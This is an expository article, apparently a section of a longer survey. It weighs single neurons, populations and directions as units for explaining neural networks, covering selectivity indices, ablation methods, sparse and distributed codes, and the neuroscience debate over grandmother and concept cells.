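# Single neurons, populations and directions as the units for explaining neural networks

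## Neurons, selectivity and kinds of neural code

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements, loosely modelled on brain cells, which pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Engineers can read every number in the network, but they learn very little about how it works from the numbers alone. To explain it, researchers have to divide the network into parts and describe what each part does, and they disagree about what the parts are.

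Since before modern AI, neuroscientists have argued about whether a single brain cell can represent a particular face or word, or whether that takes a pattern across many cells. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how artificial networks compute, inherited the question and much of the vocabulary. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a researcher must choose what kind of part to study before starting the analysis, and that looking at neurons one by one will reveal little if the network stores information in combinations of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore recommend testing the choice of part like any other hypothesis.

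### Units, activation space and directions

In the simplest networks, a unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectifier, replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the unit's activation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain neurons of this sort. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define a neuron as one coordinate of the list of numbers that comes out of the nonlinear function in a transformer layer. In convolutional networks, which process images, a small filter slides over the picture and gives an output at each position, and the resulting grid is a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions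 for Generalization*, count the whole map as one unit and average over the grid when they need a single number.

A layer with two units has two activations, which define a point on a plane. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has layers of 4,096 units, so the state of such a layer is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per unit. This space is the layer's activation space, and the point moves when the network receives a different photograph.

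A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units. The position of the current activations along a direction is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight in that direction. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the direction runs along an axis. Much of the argument between people who study neurons and people who study directions is about whether those axes deserve special treatment.

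### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A neural code is the rule that links things in the world to patterns of activity. The standard definitions of local and distributed codes come from a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, which Plaut and McClelland quote in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. In a local code, each thing has its own computing element, whose activity alone identifies that thing. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, also count a code as local if several neurons represent one thing, provided that none of them also represents another.

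Sparseness describes what share of the neurons is active for any one thing. The share is small in a sparse code and about half in a fully dense one. The table shows what this means for 100 units that can only be on or off. Its last column follows Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*.

| Code | Units active per item | Items the code can tell apart | Items it can hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
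| Local, one unit per item | 1 | 100 | any number |
| Sparse, five units per item | 5 | about 75 million | several |
| Dense | about 50 on average | about 10^30 | one |

A local code is easy to decode, and a network using one can learn to associate a response with an item in a single trial. But the code can represent relatively few items, and Foldiak and Endres add that what the network learns about one item does not carry over to similar items, because their representations do not overlap. A dense code can represent many more items and generalizes well, but it is hard to decode and cannot represent two patterns at once without ambiguity.

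A sparse code need not be local, as the middle row of the table shows. Only 5% of the units are active for any item, but if the code uses all its patterns, every unit takes part in about 3.8 million of them, and no single unit's activity identifies an item. Something similar seems to hold in the brain. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate that a familiar object activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. That code is very sparse, but the region has around a billion neurons, so about two million of them would respond to each object, and each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

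Whether a code is local also depends on which set of things it is taken to represent, so calling a code "local" is incomplete without naming that set. In Plaut and McClelland's example, an early model of reading has a layer with one unit for each letter in each position of a four-letter word. The layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since "time" activates four units and each of them also helps represent other words.

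Sparseness and selectivity are easily confused because they often occur together. Sparseness describes how many neurons respond to one stimulus, while selectivity describes how much more one neuron responds to some stimuli than to others. Rolls and Treves (1990) distinguished the two, using "fine tuning" for a neuron that responds to only a small proportion of stimuli. Neurons can be selective without the population's response being sparse. If a population consisted of 100 neurons that all fired for the same rare face and for nothing else, each would be extremely selective, but all 100 would respond to that face.

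### Measuring selectivity

For networks that sort inputs into classes, the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues puts a number on this. One computes the unit's average activation for each class, takes the highest of these averages, and compares it with the average over all the other classes:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

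If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0 to 1. A unit scores 0 if its average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if only one class activates it.

Suppose a layer has one unit for each of four classes, A to D. The unit for A averages 1 for class A and 0 for the rest, so its index is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. The other three units also score 1.

Now let a layer of only two units handle the same classes with a binary code: A is 00, B is 01, C is 10 and D is 11. The first unit is on for C and D. Its highest class mean is 1, and the other three classes average (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, so its index is (1 − 1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 0.5. The second unit scores 0.5 as well. By this measure the layer is half as selective as the first one, yet it has lost nothing, since the pair of activations still identifies every class. Directions make the reading-off simple. The sum of the two activations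 is 2 for D and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold at 1.5 picks out D. The second activation minus the first is highest for B, and similar combinations pick out A and C. (The binary layer does have the weakness of dense codes: if B and C are present together, 01 and 10 merge into 11, which means D.)

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class scores low on the index. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.7 for class A, 0.8 for B, 0.9 for C and 1.0 for D, and that it hardly varies within a class. Its index is (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. Yet anyone who knew the four averages could identify the class from this unit alone.

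High scores can mislead too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet that scored 0.92, with monarch butterflies as its highest-scoring class. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs. But its activation was exactly zero for 5.8% of the 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly. Even at the lower threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. The index compares averages, so it does not measure how much the classes overlap or account for how rare a class is. Monarchs made up only 1,241 of more than 720,000 images, so even a modest share of the others was enough to outnumber them.

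### Ablation

Researchers measure a unit's selectivity by observing its activity. To learn whether the network depends on the unit, they remove it and measure the effect on the network, a procedure called ablation. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that technical constraints make this difficult for single neurons in a living brain. In an artificial network it takes a line of code. The experimenter fixes the unit's activation at one value for all inputs and measures the unit's importance by how much performance drops.

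The value a unit is set to during ablation matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary because it may not be a neutral state for the component. If a unit's activation is normally around 5, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network a signal it never received in training, and the damage may come from the signal being unfamiliar. The main alternative is mean ablation, which fixes the unit at its average activation over some set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies from input to input and preserves whatever is constant, which keeps the network closer to its usual state.

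Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in convolutional networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. This is probably because the units passed through a rectifier, which makes zero a common value for a unit, whereas the mean may be a rare one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a language model reads a true statement and 2 when it reads a false version. Setting the neuron to 3, the midpoint, removes the difference between the two. Setting it to 2 imitates the false statement. Setting it to 0 overshoots, because 0 is three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. In this case zero ablation adds a strong signal of falsehood instead of removing a signal, and a researcher who had not checked the neuron's natural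 values would not know. Mean ablation may also miss the midpoint, because the mean depends on the data used to compute it.

Even a well-chosen ablation can underestimate a unit's importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) observe in *Selectivity considered harmful* that several units may hold copies of the same information, in which case removing any one of them reduces performance only slightly. A small drop in performance shows that the network can do without the removed unit while the rest are intact, but that unit may still have been contributing before its removal.

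### Three tests for a unit of explanation

Someone who proposes a neuron, or anything else, as a part for explaining a network may intend it to serve any of three purposes.

In one sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can say in words what it responds to. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a good description should say which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. In their example, a neuron responds to pets. A judge who sees only the pictures that activate it, two dogs and a cat, will accept "animals" as readily as "pets". Pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, which do not activate it, show that "animals" is too broad. Being describable is also different from having a high selectivity index. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in one AlexNet layer scored above 0.9. For the layer before it,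 they showed volunteers images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for only about 3% of the units.

A unit can also have a causal effect on the network's behavior, which researchers measure with ablation and related interventions. Hu and colleagues stress that a network may not use the information an observer can decode from it. In people, too, an experimenter can decode an object's category from activity in large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize the object.

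The most demanding use of a unit is to predict what the network will do in cases that played no part in building the explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks prediction highest of six kinds of claim. The lowest is that a representation contains some information, and the second highest is that intervening on a feature changes behaviour. According to the paper, a positive result at one level does not answer the question at another.

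A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ahmad and colleagues searched four language models for neurons and other components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, which makes them easy to label. They then measured how much each contributed when the model judged whether a statement was true. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect. Many others that were just as easy to label had no effect or pushed the model away from the correct verdict. Some of these were still useful for prediction, because their contributions changed almost linearly as the experimenters weakened the signal from the main neurons. Measurements at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at untested strengths.

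The dispute over single neurons intensified in 2018, when Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units in image classifiers were no more important than unselective ones. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos found that training networks to have more selective units reduced their accuracy.

### The candidates

The single neuron is the most convenient unit for explaining a neural network because the architecture already defines it, without the need to learn a new set of axes. Its main drawback is that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. This problem may affect some neurons more than others, even within one network. Dravid and colleagues report that neurons which recur across independently trained models become more selective as models grow, while most of the rest stay mixed.

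A population is a group of neurons that a researcher studies through its joint activity. The individual neurons may be uninterpretable, and the explanation is based on patterns across the group, such as which inputs put it into similar states or whether two kinds of information occupy separate regions of activation space. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) finds that networks without specialized neurons often keep different computations in separate subspaces that each span several directions and share many neurons.

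A direction has some of the convenience of a neuron because it yields one number for each input, but it can draw on any number of neurons. Interpretability researchers often call a meaningful direction a "feature", though *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that others use the word for neurons or parts of a circuit, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the field has increasingly shifted from neurons towards features, and researchers expect, as they did with neurons, that strengthening or suppressing a feature will change the matching behaviour. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions, so researchers who use directions need a method for choosing among them, and their explanations depend partly on that method.

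## The case for single cells: grandmother cells and concept cells

The oldest case for single neurons comes from neuroscience. A grandmother cell, a term that began as a joke, is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one particular person or thing, such as one's grandmother, and on its own represents that person or thing. Few neuroscientists have defended the idea in that form. But in 2005, researchers recording from human patients reported cells that look much like grandmother cells, and neuroscientists have argued since about what those cells represent.

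### From gnostic neurons to grandmother cells

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the serious version of the idea, which came before the joke, to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski. In a 1967 book, Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each responding to one complex thing such as a face, a hand or a place. He expected these neurons to sit together in regions he called gnostic fields, one for each class of thing, so that damage to a field would destroy a person's ability to recognize that class but not others.

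Konorski extrapolated from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific shapes. He also drew on evidence from brain damage. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, have trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some brain-damaged patients lose the ability to recognize faces in particular. From 1969 Gross's laboratory reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively for hands and faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation.

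Jerry Lettvin told the joke to students at MIT. Gross dates it to 1967 in one place and to about 1969 in another. The later date fits better, since the story borrows the hero of *Portnoy's Complaint*, a 1969 novel. In the joke, a neurosurgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or in a caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, who is obsessed with his mother. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but cannot remember his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

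Even the joke involves thousands of cells rather than one, and the surgeon learns what they do by ablating them as well as recording from them.

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow gave single neurons their most influential defence, in a paper called *Single units and sensation*. Barlow reduced it to five statements and called them dogmas:

1. To understand what a nervous system does, one must study how individual cells interact, and not some larger or smaller level.
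2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few neurons out of a very large number at the top of the system, each standing for events about as complex as those a word stands for.
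5. When such a neuron fires fast, it is highly certain that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow rejected the grandmother cell, although his fourth dogma can sound like it. He argued that a single cell could not represent everything a person perceives on seeing a grandmother. Just as it takes several words to describe an old woman in a red dress standing at the door, it takes several cells to perceive her. In 1890, William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. Barlow called his cells "cardinal" in response, because there are more cardinals than popes and they rank lower. He seems to have become more accepting of the grandmother cell later. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites a subsequent paper in which Barlow wrote that such cells exist and that researchers can now record from them reliably.

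### Stronger and weaker versions

People who argue about grandmother cells are often arguing about different claims, and a result that sinks one may leave another untouched.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | One cell stands for one thing and has no other role, and no other cell stands for that thing | A second cell for the same thing, or a second thing for the same cell |
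| Redundant | Many cells stand for the same thing, and none of them stands for anything else | Cells that also stand for other things |
| Readable alone | A cell fires most for one thing, and firing above some threshold identifies that thing without reference to other cells | Cells that fire just as strongly for unrelated things |

Gross uses the redundant definition, in which many cells with the same response properties might represent one grandmother, so losing a cell or two need not erase the representation of her. Gross also doubts that the monkey face cells qualify. Even the most selective ones usually fire more weakly for a variety of other faces, and they differ in which aspects of a face affect them. Gross therefore thinks a group of such cells may represent a face jointly. A defender of the readable-alone definition can accept the weaker responses, provided that a cell's strongest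 response picks out a single face.

A cell's selectivity is not enough to establish any of these versions, and none of them settles whether the brain needs the cell. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, accept that such cells may exist but doubt that they have any causal role. They found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognize a single, highly familiar object. This is strong evidence against the strict version, under which the death of one cell should sometimes cause exactly this loss. It is much weaker evidence against the redundant version. If thousands or millions of cells for one object are scattered among cells for other objects, a stroke or an injury would not destroy all of them and spare their neighbours.

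### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The recordings that revived the debate came from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began, and chose the positions for medical reasons only. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of individual neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a memory region. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used the wires to test whether any neuron responds to a person or thing no matter how it looks in a picture.

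In a screening session, usually early in the morning, the team showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. They quickly worked out which pictures had made a neuron fire. In a later session they showed three to eight different views of the subject of each of these pictures, mixed with other images, for about 89 pictures in all. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, while the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a human face.

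Over 21 sessions the team recorded 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 were mixtures from several neurons that the researchers could not separate. They counted a response only if the signal rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level, with at least two spikes (electrical pulses) between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. By that standard, 132 signals responded to at least one picture. On average, each of these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

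One neuron in the left hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures in the session. It produced about five spikes per presentation and was otherwise almost silent. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and Berry in costume as Catwoman, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry". A photograph and a string of letters share no visual features that could explain this, so the response must depend on something the patient had learned.

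A third case supports the same point. One patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a mixed signal in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower".

To test whether a response was invariant, meaning that it held across different pictures of one subject, the team treated each signal as a detector. For the Aniston neuron, the hit rate is the share of Aniston pictures that produce more spikes than a set threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that do. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of the hit rate against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of Aniston produces more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 means chance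 performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

The team then repeated the calculation for 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures, each set as large as the real one. A signal passed only if its true area was larger than all 99 random ones. The Aniston neuron had an area of 1.00 and the Berry neuron 0.99. Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 passed, with a median area of 0.94. Of those 51, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to items of food. Only eight of the 132 responded selectively to both a person's picture and the person's written name, although the team did not test names in every session.

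These results are strong evidence that some human neurons are highly selective and that their selectivity follows identity instead of appearance. They are much weaker evidence that each neuron represents only one thing, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or objects. Six of those eight were mixtures, which might combine two neurons that each responded to one subject, but the other two came from single neurons. The patients had also seen only a minute fraction of the things they knew. Three years later, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried reported in *Sparse but not "Grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe* that the Aniston neuron had also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

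Researchers now call these neurons concept cells. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, a later paper by Rey, Gori and colleagues, partly supports the name. Most of the neurons they studied in the human medial temporal lobe had a nearly binary response, on for one identity and off for others, and the picture of the person that the patient was looking at could not be identified from the response. But responses differed more often between pictures and the person's written or spoken name than between pictures. A concept cell may therefore respond differently to a person's face and name, even if it fires for both.

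### Why a lucky find implies many cells and many things

Finding an Aniston neuron at all is suspicious, because the team sampled only a few dozen signals at a time out of roughly a billion neurons and showed only about 90 pictures in a typical session.

Suppose the strict version were true, and a patient knew 10,000 things with exactly one cell for each. Only 10,000 cells in a billion would be grandmother cells. The chance that at least one of the 993 recordings came from such a cell would be about 1 in 100, and the team would also have needed to show the right picture, which lowers the odds to around 1 in 11,000. The mixed signals improve the odds somewhat because each covers several neurons, but not nearly enough to make such a find likely. So if researchers can find a cell for Aniston this way, the patient must have a great many of them.

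The redundant version fits the data better, but it still predicts too few responses. Suppose all billion cells are grandmother cells, shared equally among the 10,000 things, so that each thing has 100,000 copies. If a session shows 90 different things, the chance that a given cell's thing is among them is 90 in 10,000, or 0.9%. With 47 signals per session, a responsive signal should appear in fewer than half of the sessions. The real average was more than six per session, about 15 times the predicted number. If the patient knows 30,000 things, it is about 45 times the predicted number. The easiest way to explain the gap is that each cell responds to dozens of things.

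The choice of pictures could also explain at least part of the gap. The researchers did not pick them at random from everything the patients knew. They chose famous people, asked the patients about their interests, and reused subjects that had triggered responses in the morning. If the brain devotes far more cells to celebrities and relatives than to everyday objects such as staplers, then a cell that responds to only one subject would be easier to find than the calculation assumes.

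Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked out the estimate properly. They define a neuron's sparseness, *a*, as the fraction it responds to of all the things a person can represent. This is 1/*U* for a grandmother cell in a brain that represents *U* things, and 1/2 for a fully distributed code. They assume that a neuron either responds or does not, that responses to different pictures are independent, and that all neurons have the same *a*. Before seeing any data, they treat every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

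If a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of *a*:

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. Consider a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100. The curve peaks at 1% and its average is 2/102, or about 2%. If the person knows 20,000 things, a neuron that responds to 1% of them responds to 200. A grandmother cell whose picture happened to be in the set would produce the same curve, so this result gives almost no information about whether the neuron responds to one thing or to 200.

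The information comes from looking at many neurons together, including those that never responded. Waydo and colleagues extended the method to whole sessions and applied it to 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the strict response threshold used in 2005, the average of the session curves peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the peak was 0.70% and the mean 1.2%. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

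At 0.54%, a typical picture would activate about five million of the region's billion neurons. The previous section's estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron assumes this value and an adult who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. The figure of two million neurons corresponds to the lower value of 0.23%, at which each neuron would respond to about 23 to 69 objects.

The method assumes that responses are independent, which is a weakness. With *a* at 0.54%, a typical session should produce about 16 responsive signals, which together respond to about 18 pictures. The real sessions averaged only eight responsive signals, which together responded to 16 pictures. Half the expected number of signals is a large discrepancy, although Waydo and colleagues consider the overall fit very good. It suggests that responses are bunched, with some neurons reacting to several pictures and many to none.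 Sessions like those of 2005 would produce bunching, because they include several views of the same person and a neuron that responds to one view tends to respond to the others.

Other biases could make the estimates too low or too high. Some of the silent neurons may play no part in recognizing objects, and including them would make the code look too sparse. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive neurons, the mean at the strict threshold rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. On the other hand, an electrode in the hippocampus may have more than 100 neurons within range and detect only a handful, since most stay quiet for the whole session. Familiar pictures may also provoke more responses than unfamiliar ones. For these reasons, they regard their figures as an upper limit and allow that some neurons may be sparser still.

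They also suggest that the neurons may signal that something is familiar or has appeared recently, which would help the case for single cells. The relevant set would then be the few hundred things the memory system is currently tracking, rather than the tens of thousands a person knows. A neuron with the same value of *a* might respond to only one or a few of those few hundred. Millions of neurons would still respond to each thing, so the redundant version might hold but the strict version would not.

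Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, tested the grandmother-cell hypothesis against the same 2005 data. They calculated that a code made of grandmother cells can store information efficiently, contrary to the usual impression. But on their account, grandmother cells could exist only alongside other cells that represent the input with the rival, distributed kind of code.

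### Bowers's defence and the replies

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, made the fullest modern case for local codes in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He criticized parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of psychology that models the mind with networks whose units each help represent many things. Supporters of PDP often claimed that their models resembled the brain and that local models did not. Bowers argued that recordings from single neurons favored local models.

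He starts by distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In the reading model described earlier, the word "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and slightly activates the unit for "blue", because the words share letters. The second unit still codes only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a neuron that fires strongly for one face and weakly for several similar ones could still code for a single face.

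Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never defines "codes for". They think the most sensible reading is that it describes where the network stores its knowledge. If the unit for "time" is removed from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, because only that unit's connections stored that fact. But this is a claim about connections, while the recordings Bowers relied on measure activity. A pattern of activity spread over many neurons could occur whether the knowledge is stored in one unit's connections or across those of many units. This seems right, and it limits what either side can prove from recordings.

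Bowers takes PDP to be committed to dense codes, in which many units are active for each thing and each unit responds to unrelated things. If so, every highly selective neuron would be evidence against the theory. Plaut and McClelland disagree. They distinguish between how many units are active for each thing and how unrelated the things that activate each unit are, and they say that a network can end up anywhere on either scale, depending on what it has to learn. Codes tend to be denser when similar inputs call for similar outputs, because overlap helps the network generalize, and sparser when similar inputs call for different outputs, as with words and faces, because overlap would cause confusion. Plaut and McClelland add that most of the researchers Bowers cites to show that PDP is committed to dense codes themselves advocate local codes.

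They make the stronger case about what the theory says, but selective neurons are not evidence for a theory that allows every degree of sparseness. Bowers had anticipated something like this, and wrote that if PDP models did learn sparse or local codes, people would have to fundamentally rethink the whole approach.

His main evidence was the recordings. Besides the human concept cells, he cited a monkey study in which one temporal-lobe neuron responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to one other. Plaut and McClelland point out that this neuron was one of 850. Nobody had varied the face systematically, so the neuron may have responded to some feature that was distinctive within the set but common outside it. And if the other 849 neurons coded for faces that were not in the set, the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too. To prove that a neuron responds to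 only one thing, a researcher would have to test it with every other possible stimulus.

Bowers also responded to the sparseness estimate, suggesting that the 50 to 150 stimuli that activate a neuron might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland call this a mistake. Waydo and colleagues define *a* as a fraction of distinct stimuli, so a neuron that responded to only one of them would have *a* = 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of distinct stimuli a person recognizes. With *a* at 0.2% or more, *U* could be at most 500, and people recognize far more than 500 things. The arithmetic is correct given that definition, but Bowers's suggestion does point to a real weakness in the data. When a session contains several views of one person, a count of the pictures that activate a neuron can exceed the count of things it responds to. Even if one divided the estimate by five or ten, though, a neuron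 would still respond to several things.

In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) welcome Bowers's attempt to connect psychological models with recordings but disagree with several of his claims. They argue that distributed, local and grandmother-cell codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so measuring sparseness makes more sense than arguing over labels. They also doubt that the brain uses a single scheme. They think the evidence suggests that the areas that first receive sensory input use distributed codes, and that later areas use sparser and more invariant ones.

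Their proposal makes the question measurable but also changes it. As the previous section showed, a code can be very sparse without any neuron's activity identifying an item, so a sparseness score cannot by itself show whether a single cell's activity identifies one.

The most searching objection in the exchange is about what counts as one thing. This is easy to decide for a grandmother, but Plaut and McClelland ask about the piece of toast that Bowers had for breakfast on a particular morning. He had never seen it before, so he cannot have recognized it with a cell for that piece of toast. A local theory therefore needs cells for classes, such as toast in general. But toast can be white or brown, burnt or pale, with butter or with Marmite, and any of these differences may matter on some occasion. However many cells the theorist adds, they will miss some difference. If every past piece of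 toast instead has its own cell, and all these cells contribute to recognizing the next piece, the knowledge is spread over many cells and the theory is no longer local. A distributed code can represent two slices with patterns that overlap where the slices are alike and differ where they are not.

Bowers answered both comments in 2010, and has since complained that critics keep attacking a version of the theory that nobody holds. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he describes a grandmother cell as one that responds most strongly to one category and less strongly to similar ones, with a threshold to separate them. He adds that the theory has only ever been about familiar things, and that nobody proposed individual neurons for novel faces or unfamiliar words. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers,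 Martin and Gale argue that experiments showing distributed responses to unfamiliar stimuli therefore do not test a theory about how the brain identifies familiar ones.

The restriction answers part of the objection. A new face has no cell of its own, as Bowers's theory predicts. The restriction is less helpful for toast, which is familiar as a kind even when the slice is new, because the theory still needs a rule for which kinds get cells. Words are the easiest case for a local theory because a language already has a list of them.

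Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects that this defence shows that the data allow grandmother cells but not that the cells exist, and by that second standard the idea never succeeded. Barwich still thinks the idea was useful, partly because neuroscientists who tried to reject it had to state the alternatives, including sparse coding, more explicitly. Bowers's version is at least testable. It predicts that when a concept cell responds to a second thing, the response will be weaker and the thing will resemble the first. A neuron that responds equally to two unrelated people would be evidence against it.

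### The superposition catastrophe

Bowers later offered a reason why a brain, or any network, should develop selective neurons at all. If a system has to keep several things active at once, distributed patterns can blend into a mixture from which nobody can recover the originals. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named this problem the superposition catastrophe. (It is separate from superposition in the sense used for language models, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions.)

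With three-letter words, the letter layer of the reading model represents "bat" by activating the units for B in first place, A in second and T in third. If the layer holds "bat" and "pig" together, six units are active: B and P in first place, A and I in second, and T and G in third. But "bag" and "pit" activate the same six units, as do "big" and "pat", so someone who sees only this layer's activity cannot tell which of the three pairs is present. Adding up the activity from both words does not help, because each unit's total is the same for all three pairs. A layer with one unit per word avoids this ambiguity, because no other pair of words activates the units for "bat" and "pig".

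In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested whether a network would learn this solution on its own. They trained a recurrent network, one whose activity at each step feeds into the next, to hold several words at once over the same set of units. Although nothing in the design required local codes, the network developed units selective for individual letters and words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

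In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2016), the same team found that the networks that recalled new words were the ones that had learned local codes. This addresses the concern that such a network only memorizes its training words, which would follow if each unit stood for a whole word and was useless for others. A code can instead be local for letters and still work for new words, which combine the same letters in new ways.

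The experiments add to the single-cell view a reason for selectivity that researchers can strengthen or weaken, which the recordings cannot provide. They also show that selective units can appear in the same kind of network that PDP researchers build, which supports Plaut and McClelland's claim that PDP is not committed to dense codes.

But the argument favours sparse codes almost as much as local ones. The earlier code, with 100 units and five active per item, has about 75 million possible patterns. If it stores 10,000 items with patterns chosen at random, two items with no units in common activate ten units, which contain 252 possible sets of five. Two of those sets are the real items, and the chance that any of the other 250 is also a stored item is only about 3%. A reader with a list of the stored patterns can therefore nearly always tell which two items are present. Related items would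 overlap more than random ones, and the risk of confusion grows as more items become active together. Still, a system can avoid the catastrophe without giving each item its own cell. In the medial temporal lobe, well under 1% of neurons are active for a typical picture, compared with 5% of units in this example.

### Concept cells in changing contexts

If a concept cell can be interpreted on its own, it should respond to a person the same way in every situation. If it fires for Aniston in one story but not in another, its activity represents a combination of person and situation, and an observer would need other cells to interpret it.

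Rey and colleagues tested this in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (2025). Patients with implanted electrodes learned two stories about the same person or place and later recalled them. Nearly all the neurons that responded to the person or place responded the same way in both stories. The researchers could use the neurons as a group to decode which person or place a story was about, but not which of the two stories it was.

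In a 2026 study from the University of Bonn, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, patients compared pictures to answer different questions, such as which of two things is bigger. The neurons whose activity depended on the picture were mostly different from those whose activity depended on the question.

Both results support only the weakest version of the case for single cells. They suggest that an observer can often read a concept cell without knowing the context, and they are evidence against the view that neurons in this region mainly have mixed selectivity, responding to combinations of variables. They don't support the claim that each cell has only one subject, since a neuron could respond to both Aniston and Kudrow equally steadily in every story. The Bonn result also leaves a role for groups of cells, because the brain has to combine neurons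 that separately represent the question and the picture to remember which went with which.

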